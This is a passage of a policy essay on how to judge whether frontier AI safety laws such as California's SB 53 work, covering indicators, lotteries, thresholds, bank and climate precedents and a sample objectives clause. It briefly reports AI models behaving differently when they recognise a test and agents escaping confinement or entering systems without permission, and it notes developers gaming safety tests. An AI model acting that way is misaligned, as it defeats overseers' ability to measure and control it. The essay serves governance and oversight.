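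Scores can also change for trivial reasons. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, put 160 dangerous requests to 11 language models, wording each request in 20 slightly different ways without changing its meaning. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points, and for one it varied by 20. These were fairly small models, and the leading ones may be steadier. But a reviewer who saw a model's score rise by 5 points in a year would need to know whether the testers had used the same wording or averaged over many versions. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

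Theft of a model's weights is closely linked to catastrophe, because a thief can strip out the safeguards. But developers may not notice a theft, and SB 53 rarely requires them to report one. To get data without waiting for real thefts, a regulator could hire people to attempt break-ins and record how often they succeed.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, with and without a policy. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a difficult test. With AI at that level, it fell to 0.4 per cent if developers protected their models and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. By these figures, the safeguards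 would remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk.

Nobody can check that forecast against a count of epidemics, for the same reason that nobody can check a cap on catastrophes. A reviewer can check the same people's forecasts of more common events, such as next year's number of serious hacks, but skill at those may not carry over to rare ones. Experienced forecasters also disagree widely. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Replacing half the panel could therefore change the estimate more than a law would. A reviewer would do better to ask the same people every year for their estimates and what had changed their minds.

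### More incidents, or better reporting?

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) recorded 947 safety and operational events at its sites in fiscal year 2022, 1,104 in 2023, 1,059 in 2024 and 917 in 2025. It advises readers to consider changes in the amount of work and in reporting practices before interpreting the trend. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that a drive to report precursors can uncover many safety gaps. A company that starts to take safety seriously may therefore look more dangerous at first.

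Reports of AI incidents may also rise because there are more incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. Dividing the number of reports by the amount of AI use corrects for growth in use, but not for changes in how willing people are to report incidents.

A reviewer can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the earlier check of official files against incidents that outsiders found, in more than one year. Suppose companies file 40 reports in one year, and the files contain 5 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or a quarter. This implies a total of about 160 incidents. Two years later companies file 90 reports, and the files contain 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 60 per cent, which implies a total of about 150. Reports have more than doubled, but the estimated number of incidents has hardly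 changed. Samples of 20 give only rough estimates.

Companies find it harder to hide a serious incident than a minor one, so if reports of minor incidents double while reports of serious ones stay level, better reporting is a likelier explanation than more incidents. Automatic logs also help distinguish the two, because software can record every attempt by an agent to reach a forbidden network, whether or not an employee thinks it worth reporting.

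### What happens when a measure brings rewards

In the early 2000s, the British government rated English hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met targets. Managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's measured is what matters* (2006).

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Some of the improvement was real, but some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within the four hours. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged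 from fewer than 10 per cent to more than half. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had checked the data systematically.

AI developers would have similar opportunities. A company could train its models on questions like those in a public safety test, or describe an escape as a fault in the testing software. It could also test less thoroughly so that it has less to disclose. As LawAI points out, the quarterly summaries that California receives about internal-use risk cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out.

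Using several indicators makes this kind of manipulation harder. If a developer's scores on public tests improve while hired intruders break in more often, the reviewer has reason to suspect that the developer trained its models for the tests. Unannounced checks also help. An independent tester could keep its scenarios secret and choose the date, and an inspector could ask for the logs of a randomly chosen week.

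Legislators can also avoid attaching penalties to the indicators that they most need companies to report honestly. In aviation, people who report safety problems have some protection from sanctions, and LawAI suggests that Europe could do something similar for AI developers. A law could punish a company for concealing an incident but not for having one. Such a law could tempt companies not to look for incidents, so LawAI also recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

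Regulators have an interest in the results too. An agency that wants the legislature to renew its law may choose the indicators that make the law look most successful, even if no company has manipulated them. At least some of the data should therefore come from people whose jobs do not depend on the law's success.

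## How can anyone tell what would have happened without the law?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but a reviewer can look for a similar case, such as developers the law didn't cover, or covered developers before it took effect. These comparisons can show whether a law changed what developers do, but not how many catastrophes it prevented.

### Drawing lots

The most reliable comparison comes from choosing at random which developers must comply first. Suppose a law requires outside audits, starting in January for half of the developers and a year later for the rest. On average, the two groups will be alike in everything except the audits, including things nobody has measured, such as how much their managers care about safety. If the first group tightens its security more during the year, the audits are the likely reason.

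Most evidence about laws is weaker than this. *Randomizing Law*, an article by three American law professors, compares such evidence to a drug study in which patients choose whether to take the medicine or the placebo. It also notes that people often call new laws experiments, though few have a randomly chosen control group. For example, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 California's "experiment in frontier AI governance", but its duties began for every covered developer on the same day.

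A lottery works only if auditing one group doesn't affect the other, which is doubtful for AI. Developers watch each other and hire each other's staff. If an audited company found a better way to secure its models and unaudited rivals copied it, the audits would have worked, but the gap between the groups would shrink. Some developers also sell one product worldwide, so a change they make for one country's law can reach users in the countries a reviewer had hoped to use for comparison.

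### Ten ways to choose two developers

Because there are so few frontier developers, even a perfect lottery may not separate a law's effect from chance. Suppose a country has five developers, A to E, and a lottery selects A and B for audits. A year later, A and B have increased their safety testing more than any of the others. Even if the audits had no effect, there was a one in ten chance of this result, because the lottery was equally likely to select any of the ten possible pairs.

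The reviewer then works out how likely that result would be if the audits made no difference, so that each developer's increase in testing would have been the same whichever two were drawn. The lottery could have produced ten pairs: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. Only one of them contains the two developers with the largest increases, so this result would occur 1 time in 10 even if the audits had no effect. No other result could favour the audits more, so the reviewer could never meet the usual 5 per cent standard by drawing two developers from five.

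If the lottery selected five developers out of ten, there would be 252 possible groups. If the audits were useless, the most favourable result, in which every audited developer outdoes every unaudited one, would occur only 1 time in 252, or 0.4 per cent of the time. The reviewer could get this probability down to 5 per cent with as few as six developers, three of them audited, because there would be 20 possible groups. With six developers, only the most favourable result would reach 5 per cent.

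Running a thousand tests per developer would measure each increase more precisely but would not solve this, because there would still be only ten pairs. The calculation also depends on the lottery. If a law instead covers the two largest developers, they may have increased their testing most simply because they are the largest.

### Just above and just below a threshold

A legal threshold can sometimes stand in for a lottery, as it did for the American water suppliers described earlier. Companies just above the threshold should be much like those just below it, except that they have to comply with the law. This holds only if companies can't choose which side they fall on and no other rule starts at the same threshold.

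To estimate SB 53's effect, a reviewer could compare companies just above and just below its $500 million revenue threshold, such as one earning $550 million and one earning $450 million. But there may be only one or two companies in each group. The companies with the most capable models earn many billions, so the law may affect them differently from companies near the threshold.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers can choose how much computing power to use. Some might stay just below that threshold to avoid the rules. Models below the threshold would then come disproportionately from these developers, and a reviewer who treated those models as typical would misjudge the law's effect. A cluster of models just under the threshold would suggest that developers were doing this.

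### Covered and uncovered developers, before and after

A reviewer can also compare how much covered and uncovered developers changed, using the difference-in-differences method from the juice study. If covered developers go from 10 published safety tests per model to 18, and uncovered ones go from 6 to 11, the law's estimated effect is 8 minus 5, or 3 more tests per model. The groups may start at different levels, but the reviewer has to assume that without the law both would have changed by the same amount.

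Comparing people affected by a law with people who aren't works best when there are many in each group. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study how access to ChatGPT affects software development, comparing programmers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. A researcher studying how the ban affected ChatGPT's developer would have had only one company to observe.

Companies that act first also tend to be unusual. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, found that early users of AI tools were completing far more code changes than their colleagues even before they adopted the tools. The study therefore compared programmers with their own earlier records and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

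AI developers that published safety frameworks before any law required them are probably unusual too. SB 53 may appear to have had no effect on them even if it stops them from abandoning or weakening the practice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Standards might have fallen without the law, so a reviewer who assumed they would have stayed level could underestimate its effect.

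Zhu also compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified which commitments had changed and in which direction. The accounts failed to do so for 60 per cent of the significant changes in three revisions before 2026, and for 67 per cent in five later ones.

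Disclosure did not improve, but the rise could easily be chance. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight revisions as the "before" group. If each revision counts equally, 16 of them show a rise at least as large as the real one, so a rise this large would occur about 29 per cent of the time even if the date made no difference. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the comparison. The comparison also leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, one of them in 2026.

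Even a clear improvement would have been hard to credit to California's law, because some of the companies it covers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to keep a changelog explaining how and why their frameworks changed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes overlapping laws in New York and Illinois, which will make it even harder to separate the effects of each law.

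### A weighted comparison group

If a law covers a whole country, there may be no other country similar enough to compare it with. Researchers can instead use a weighted average of several countries, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the country's record before the law. They then assume that the average after that point shows what would have happened there without the law.

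Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used this method to study the EU's AI Act. They compared the EU with a blend of economies that was about half United States, with smaller shares of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. Their measure of AI patenting was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU than in the blend. To test whether this gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 other economies as if it had passed the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, which gives a probability of 7 in 12, or 58 per cent, that chance alone would produce a result ranked at least as high. With only 12 economies, the lowest probability the test could have given was 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent.

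The study's starting point is 2021, when the European Commission had only proposed the Act, and it has just one year of data after that. The EU was also planning to spend heavily on technology, and Tomić and Dragičević accept that they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. They used other tests as well and found no fall in European AI patenting, but patents don't show whether AI became safer.

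For a frontier AI law, a reviewer might compare an American company with a blend of developers from countries without such laws. But there are few such developers to choose from, and a blend that matched the company's past spending on safety might stop matching it as soon as one of the companies released a much better model.

### Following the paper trail

When there is no good comparison group, a reviewer can trace the steps by which the law is supposed to have worked and look for evidence of each. For example, a security team might ask for money in March and be refused, the company's lawyers might warn in May that the new law requires better protection, and the board might approve the money in June. The law probably made the difference if the minutes show that the board acted because of the lawyers' warning, but probably not if the board had already approved the money in April, before the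 warning. This method depends on complete records and on the reviewer taking other explanations seriously.

Anthropic's compliance framework shows what a reviewer can and can't learn from public documents. Its changelog begins in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found that its promise to explain changes within 30 days follows the law almost word for word. It would be hard to argue that the law didn't influence that promise. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check what changed, and the wording doesn't show whether anyone tested a model differently.

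Developers' own statements are weaker evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit mentions of the EU's AI Act and found few. Many of those on model and dataset pages claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users. Such mentions are a poor measure of the law's effect, because developers can comply without citing the law or cite it without changing anything. In a survey covered in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small companies reported removing or downgrading features to comply with rules. Some may have blamed the rules for decisions they would have made anyway.

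### How regulators judged the bank reforms

Bank regulators have already tried to evaluate reforms meant to prevent rare disasters. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments rescued large banks because their collapse would have damaged the whole economy. Banks that expect a rescue have a reason to take too much risk, and investors will lend to them cheaply. After the crisis, governments required the largest banks to hold more capital to absorb losses, supervised them more closely and planned how to wind them down without taxpayers' money.

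The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* in 2020. The board could not observe the risk of a crisis directly, and large banks seldom fail, so it looked for signs that the reforms were working as intended. These included banks' capital, their credit ratings and how much more cheaply large banks could borrow than others.

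Whether that borrowing advantage fell depends on the baseline. Measured by the price of insurance against a bank's default, it was significantly lower in 2012–19 than in 2009–11, just after the crisis. But it was not significantly lower over the whole period after the crisis than in the years before it. Neither baseline is good, because the crisis distorted prices and investors had underestimated the risks beforehand.

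The board also compared banks that the reforms covered with banks they didn't. In 2011 both groups held capital equal to about 12 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. By 2018 the covered banks held about 16 per cent, much more than the others. But most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and other new rules had raised capital requirements for all banks. The board did not try to isolate the effects of the extra capital requirements or the closer supervision.

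One of its best comparisons was between the debt of a bank's parent company and the debt of the bank's subsidiaries. Under most of the wind-down plans, people who had lent to the parent would lose money while the subsidiaries kept operating. If investors believed the plans, they should have treated the parent's debt as riskier than the subsidiaries' debt, and from 2014 they did. The parent and subsidiaries belong to the same group, so the group's general health can't explain the difference. A reviewer of an AI law could compare how one developer tests its largest models, which the law covers, with how it tests its smaller ones, although the largest models might get more attention even without the law.

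In its final report, the Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society. The benefits included a lower chance of a crisis, which the board had to estimate with a model. The board was partly judging its own work, since it had proposed the reforms, although six academics advised on the evaluation. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, objected that the evaluation took too narrow a view of what capital does. For example, banks with plenty of capital have less need to shrink after losses, which protects the rest of the system.

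Two years later, Credit Suisse failed. The Swiss authorities had a plan ready that would have made investors bear the losses and left the bank with ample capital. They doubted the plan would restore confidence, so they arranged for UBS to buy the bank with state support instead. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) still judged the international framework sound, because the plan had been a workable alternative. Weder di Mauro's *Still Too Big To Fail?* (2024) says the decision not to use the plan raised doubts about the whole regime.

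Both views have some support. Shareholders and some creditors did lose money, unlike in many earlier failures, but the IMF's *More Work is Needed to Make Big Banks Resolvable* (2024) observes that taxpayers were "once again on the hook" in the failures of 2023. The earlier evaluation had measured whether banks were prepared and whether investors believed the plans, but it could not measure whether a government would use a plan under pressure. Similarly, an AI developer's plan for shutting down a dangerous model might pass every inspection and still go unused when it is needed.

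### Which questions can a reviewer answer?

For AI laws, too, a reviewer can learn much more about what companies do than about the disasters they avoid.

| Question about the law | Useful evidence | Prospect of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers disclose more? | Old and new documents, from covered and uncovered developers | Good |
| Did they test more thoroughly? | Dated test plans and results | Fair, with access to company records |
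| Did they improve security? | Staged break-ins before and after the law | Fair, if someone starts before the law does |
| Did it prevent catastrophes? | No catastrophes to compare | Very poor |

To estimate a law's effect on catastrophic risk, a reviewer has to combine a measured change in behaviour with a model of the risk. Suppose a law halves the chance that thieves could steal an AI model. If half of all catastrophic risk comes from stolen models, the law has cut the total by 25 per cent. If only a tenth does, it has cut the total by 5 per cent. The reviewer can use the staged break-ins to establish the halving, but has to judge what share of the risk comes from theft.

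### Should legislators experiment on purpose?

*Randomizing Law*, by Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, argues that governments should test many more laws by lottery. Under its proposal, agencies with some experience of these trials would normally have to publish a "randomization impact statement" justifying a decision to adopt a policy. *Randomizing Regulation*, by the same three professors, suggests that trials may also help legislators agree, because opponents may both accept a trial if each side expects to be proved right. For example, a senator who thinks audits are useless and one who thinks they are essential could both vote for a two-year test.

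An obvious objection to testing laws through trials is that law is supposed to apply to everyone equally, as Legal Planet's *How About a Regulatory Action Lab?* (2012) acknowledges. The objection is stronger for AI, because exempting a developer from the law for a trial could endanger people who are not its customers and never agreed to take part. Legal Planet's *Regulatory Field Experiments?* (2012) also raises the practical difficulty that most trials give something to individuals or households, whereas regulation usually covers a whole area for a long time.

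Defenders can reply that governments already phase in laws, which leaves some people less protected for a while. The EU's AI Act, for example, banned certain practices from February 2025 and applied its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, according to Fudan University. But the Act phases in one type of duty at a time, so all developers of new general-purpose models faced the same rules from the same date, and the delay gave reviewers no comparison group.

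A regulator that can't audit every developer at once could choose the first ones by lot and compare them with those still waiting. Suppose it has enough staff to audit only four of eight developers in the first year. There are 70 possible groups of four, enough for a fair test of whether audits change behaviour, and four developers would go unaudited that year however the regulator chose. Drawing lots might still protect the public less than auditing the most dangerous developers first. The regulator could start with any that are clearly more dangerous and draw lots among the rest, although that would leave fewer companies to compare.

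Regulators could also keep the same basic protections for everyone and randomise something smaller. For example, a regulator could choose 10 of 20 planned model releases by lot and tell their developers before release that an outside team will repeat their safety tests. The team would then repeat the tests for all 20. If the developers' reports were more accurate for the 10 releases with a warning, the prospect of a check had improved their work. Because there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 releases out of 20, the regulator could detect a much smaller effect than it could by comparing a few companies.

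## How should an objectives clause be written?

If a frontier AI law's stated purpose is "to reduce catastrophic risk", a reviewer ten years later would have to decide which catastrophes count, what baseline to use, how much the risk should have fallen and by when. Drafters can avoid leaving many of these decisions to the reviewer by specifying nine things before anyone knows the results: the harm, the exposure, the baseline, the size of the change, the date, the indicators, who must supply the data, who evaluates them and what follows from each result.

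The UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* settles nearly all the questions about how to write an objectives clause. It covers greenhouse gases rather than AI, but Parliament wrote it for a harm that builds up over decades, and governments of both main parties have worked under it.

| Part of the clause | In the Climate Change Act |
|---|---|
| Harm | Net UK greenhouse gas emissions, a proxy for damage to the climate |
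| Exposure | Not used; the target covers total emissions, however much the economy grows |
| Baseline | 1990 |
| Size of change | At least 100 per cent lower, or "net zero" (originally 80 per cent) |
| Date | 2050, with a cap or "carbon budget" for every five years until then |
| Indicator | Yearly emissions of each greenhouse gas |
| Duty to supply data | A minister must give Parliament the figures every year |
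| Evaluator | An independent Climate Change Committee |
| What follows from a miss | Ministers must publish plans to make up the excess in later periods |

The committee advises on the level of each budget, and ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons. Under section 36 of the Act, it reports every year on progress, what remains to be done and whether the country is likely to meet its targets. Ministers must reply by 15 October, according to *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*.

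### The Climate Change Act's record

British emissions are now half their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The country met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track to meet the fourth.

The committee also grades the government's plans, so Parliament can learn of a likely failure years before the deadline. Under the Paris Agreement, the UK has promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent by 2030. The committee found credible plans for only 44 per cent of the cuts still needed to meet that target, and no plans at all for 17 per cent.

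It is much harder to say how far the Act caused the fall in emissions. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where the government also introduced a carbon tax in 2013. Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, compared the UK with a weighted combination of other European countries and found that the tax had cut the power sector's emissions by 20 to 26 per cent a year on average. That is evidence about the tax, which a government could have introduced without the Act. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, assessed the Act itself by interviewing people involved in climate policy.

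The law should also set a deadline for publishing the policies meant to meet its objectives. LSE's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) found that governments had generally followed the committee's advice on targets, but that a gap had opened between the targets and the policies for meeting them. The UK's Climate Change Act requires ministers to publish those policies only "as soon as is reasonably practicable" after they set a carbon budget. CCCEP's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018), a brief from a British climate research centre, recommended a fixed time limit.

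### An illustrative clause for frontier AI

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe each year the way Britain calculates its emissions, so a frontier AI law needs measurable goals beneath its main aim. The clause below is an illustration with placeholder numbers, and no legislature has proposed it. It has three layers: a long-term limit on risk, goals for reducing the precursors of catastrophe and improving safeguards, and duties to produce the evidence needed to judge success.

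> **1. Limit.** The purpose of this Act is to keep the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe involving covered developers' models at or below 1 in 1,000 in every calendar year from 2029. **2. Improvement goals.** By 2033, developers shall together reduce by at least half from 2028 levels (a) the number of serious precursors per million agent-hours and (b) the share of staged break-ins that reach a model's weights. **3. Evidence duties.** From 1 January 2028, each developer shall report every serious precursor within 72 hours, report its agent-hours every quarter, give the evaluator's testers access and keep full records for 15 years. The regulator shall not penalise a developer solely for making a truthful report. **4. Evaluator.** The evaluator, a body independent of the regulator and the developers, shall publish the results under section 2 every year. Every two years it shall publish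 its mean estimate of the probability in section 1, and its method. The regulator shall reply within four months. **5. Consequences.** (a) If the estimate exceeds the limit, or developers miss a goal, the regulator shall within six months require stronger safeguards or publish its reasons for not doing so. (b) After a catastrophe, the evaluator shall report within a year on the causes and on whether the indicators gave any warning. (c) Except for those in section 3, developers' duties under this Act end on 31 December 2038 unless the legislature renews them. Before then, the evaluator shall report on whether the expiring duties changed developers' decisions.

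An AI-enabled catastrophe has the same meaning as in the earlier sample clauses. A serious precursor is an event in which an AI agent leaves the environment its developer confined it to, or enters a computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack. An agent-hour is one hour of running time for one agent, as recorded in automatic logs.

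Developers start reporting a year before the law's other duties begin, so the evaluator has a baseline for 2028. The evaluator would still have to check for unreported incidents. It would also have to audit the logs, because a company could lower its rate by running thousands of agents that do almost nothing.

### Four futures

Suppose that in 2028 developers report 40 serious precursors in 10 million agent-hours, a rate of 4 per million. Hired intruders reach the model weights in 24 of 40 staged break-ins. The evaluator estimates the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 2,000. The table shows what a reviewer might conclude in four possible futures if the law had only one of the three layers.

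| What happens | Limit only | Improvement goals only | Evidence duties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years | Within the limit, if the estimate is right | Success if the indicators improved | Developers complied |
| One catastrophe | The limit was probably too low for the real risk | Possibly still a success | Developers complied |
| More incidents, much more use | Over the limit | Success | Developers complied |
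| Full compliance, no visible change | Within the limit | Failure | Success |

With all three layers, the reviewer would give different verdicts on two decades without a catastrophe if the danger had changed in only one of them. If precursors had fallen to 1 per million agent-hours and intruders now succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts, the reviewer could conclude that safeguards had improved a great deal. If precursors had instead risen to 8 per million and intruders succeeded more often than before, the lack of a catastrophe would offer little reassurance. The reviewer could not say in either case how many catastrophes the law had prevented.

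A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the risk had been over the limit. Suppose the reviewer had thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000, the legal limit, and a 20 per cent chance that it was 1 in 100. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 1 per cent at the lower risk and nearly 10 per cent at the higher one. If a catastrophe happened in that time, the reviewer's confidence that the limit had been met would fall from 80 to about 29 per cent.

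The other two layers would help explain what went wrong. If criminals used a model stolen from a developer that had been failing staged break-in tests for years, the regulator had a warning and did too little. If none of the indicators covered the attackers' method, the legislature would need new ones. If the attackers used a model from a developer the law didn't cover, stricter enforcement of the same duties would not have helped.

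Now suppose that by 2033 people use agents ten times as much, and developers report 160 precursors in 100 million agent-hours. The number of precursors has quadrupled, but the rate per agent-hour has fallen by 60 per cent, so the law has met its goal for precursors. But if the risk of catastrophe has grown in proportion to the number of precursors, it is now 1 in 500 a year, twice the limit. The reviewer could conclude that each hour of use had become safer but the country was in more danger. Under section 5, the regulator would then have to require stronger safeguards or explain why not.

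In the last scenario, every developer complies, but by 2033 the precursor rate is still about 4 per million and intruders succeed in 23 of 40 attempts, so the developers have missed both goals. The law may still have helped, since models have become more capable and the figures might have been worse without it. The reviewer would look for evidence that the law changed developers' decisions, such as dated launch plans or differences between releases that a regulator randomly chose for extra checks and those it didn't. If there was none, the legislature would have a good case for letting the duties lapse in 2038. It might also ask whether the missed goals mattered, because the estimated risk was within the limit all along.

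### A date when the law ends

Section 5(c) is a sunset clause. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, includes a similar one. The plan's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In the later years, officials would review at staggered times how well each part was working, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part again before the end date.

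A legislature can ignore a report, but under a sunset clause the law expires if the legislature does nothing. That is useful if the law has failed, but a deadlocked Congress could also end a successful law by accident. The risk is greater under ARI's plan because the regulator can never allow a lower margin of safety than it required in the previous cycle. The required margin could only rise for nine years, and then the requirement might end all at once.

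Nine years is long enough to see a change in precursors or staged break-ins, but far too short to judge the law by counting catastrophes. The plan doesn't specify what results would justify renewal. Congress could do so at the start by listing the indicators and the size of improvement it expects. It could also keep the reporting duties in force after the rest of the law lapsed, as the illustrative clause does, so that legislators would have data on what happens without the law.

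### Why legislators prefer vague aims

Vague aims help legislators build majorities. A senator who would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and one who would accept only 1 in 100,000 can both vote "to reduce catastrophic risk", but they may not agree on a number. A vague aim also protects legislators after the law passes, because nobody can show that the law failed to meet it.

The Climate Change Act is evidence that a precise aim can win broad support. As Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* recounts, a Labour government passed it with encouragement from the Conservative leader, David Cameron, and a Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, later raised the target to net zero. That agreement has since broken down, and a later Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has rejected the party's earlier position. Legislators who can't agree on a limit for AI risk could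 pass the other two layers first and ask the evaluator to recommend a limit later. Until then they would lack the only layer that covers total risk, but they would have a baseline when they returned to the question.

Numbers can also go out of date. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers can change the percentage for 2050 only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. They must first take the Climate Change Committee's advice and get Parliament's approval. This makes it hard for a government to weaken the target just because it is about to miss it. But ministers set the budgets for 2023 to 2032 before the net zero target existed. The committee says the country must now do better than those budgets to stay on course, so a government can meet its legal budget and still fall behind.

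AI changes much faster than power stations do, so Britain's practice of fixing carbon budgets 12 years ahead would make little sense for it. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold for covered models on a fixed cycle, and indicators could be reviewed the same way. When the evaluator replaced an indicator, it could report the old and new versions together for two years, so that readers did not mistake a change in definition for a change in safety.

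Precise duties also give people grounds to sue. Campaigners persuaded the High Court in 2022 and again in 2024 that the British government's climate plans broke the law, and the government had to write new ones. Both cases concerned whether the plans were adequate, not whether emissions were too high. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether the risk of an AI catastrophe was above 1 in 1,000. Drafters could therefore let courts enforce the duties to report, evaluate and reply, and state that an estimate above the limit does not by itself make any developer liable.

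A vague law can also end up in court. American judges sometimes have to weigh a state law's local benefits against its burden on trade between states. *The Evidence Gap*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that judges need better data on the costs and benefits of state AI laws. The firm would benefit if some of these laws were struck down, but a state that had measured what its law achieved could defend it more easily.

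### Can a demand for evidence delay action?

The most serious objection is that opponents could use a demand for measurable results to delay any law until the evidence is perfect. Researchers have already had this argument about AI policy in general. In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of AI, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions.

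Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before exploding in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had commercial ties that it did not disclose.

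They called the four milestones "unworkably vague" because it was unclear what achieving them would mean. A database of AI risks that existed before the article came out arguably already met the first milestone. The complaint is fair, and milestones, like a law's objectives, should be written so that anyone can check whether they have been met. The second milestone could become a commitment that, by the end of 2027, three independent teams will measure how much more current models improve novices' performance on five dangerous tasks than a search engine does.

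*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* separates rules that restrict developers from rules that make them produce information. Limited knowledge can justify postponing a restriction, but it is a reason to adopt an information rule sooner. The paper lists 15 "objectives" for information rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. These are really duties to follow a process, so a country could adopt all 15 and still learn little if companies hid most of their incidents. Casper and colleagues expect the required documents to change behaviour anyway, because courts and the public could examine them. They also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so the documents may not exist unless a law requires them.

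Some of the people they criticised have since moved closer to this view, or already held part of it. Bommasani said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not cause paralysis, and accepted that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, so legislators need not wait for people to be harmed before acting.

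Others still want a high bar for restrictions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. If they are right, the limit in the illustrative clause is of little use, although the other two layers do not depend on it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes justified but want stronger reasons for it, especially where society could protect itself in less restrictive ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement with their opponents.

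They also worry that people who call for government powers over AI never specify where those powers would stop. A precise clause partly answers this worry because it ties each new restriction to a result that Congress chose in advance. Such matters are worth settling early because, as the 2024 article pointed out, people who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears.

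Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues in the firm's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. But developers hold much of the information needed to understand those risks, and without a law they can keep it to themselves. Casado's test is therefore a much better argument against new restrictions than against a duty to report.

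The illustrative clause follows the same division. Its evidence duties start first and require no proof that AI is dangerous, while stronger safeguards depend on what the evidence shows. A company that wanted delay could still dispute every estimate the evaluator published, so the clause sets a six-month deadline for the regulator to act, or defend its inaction, on the evidence it has by then.
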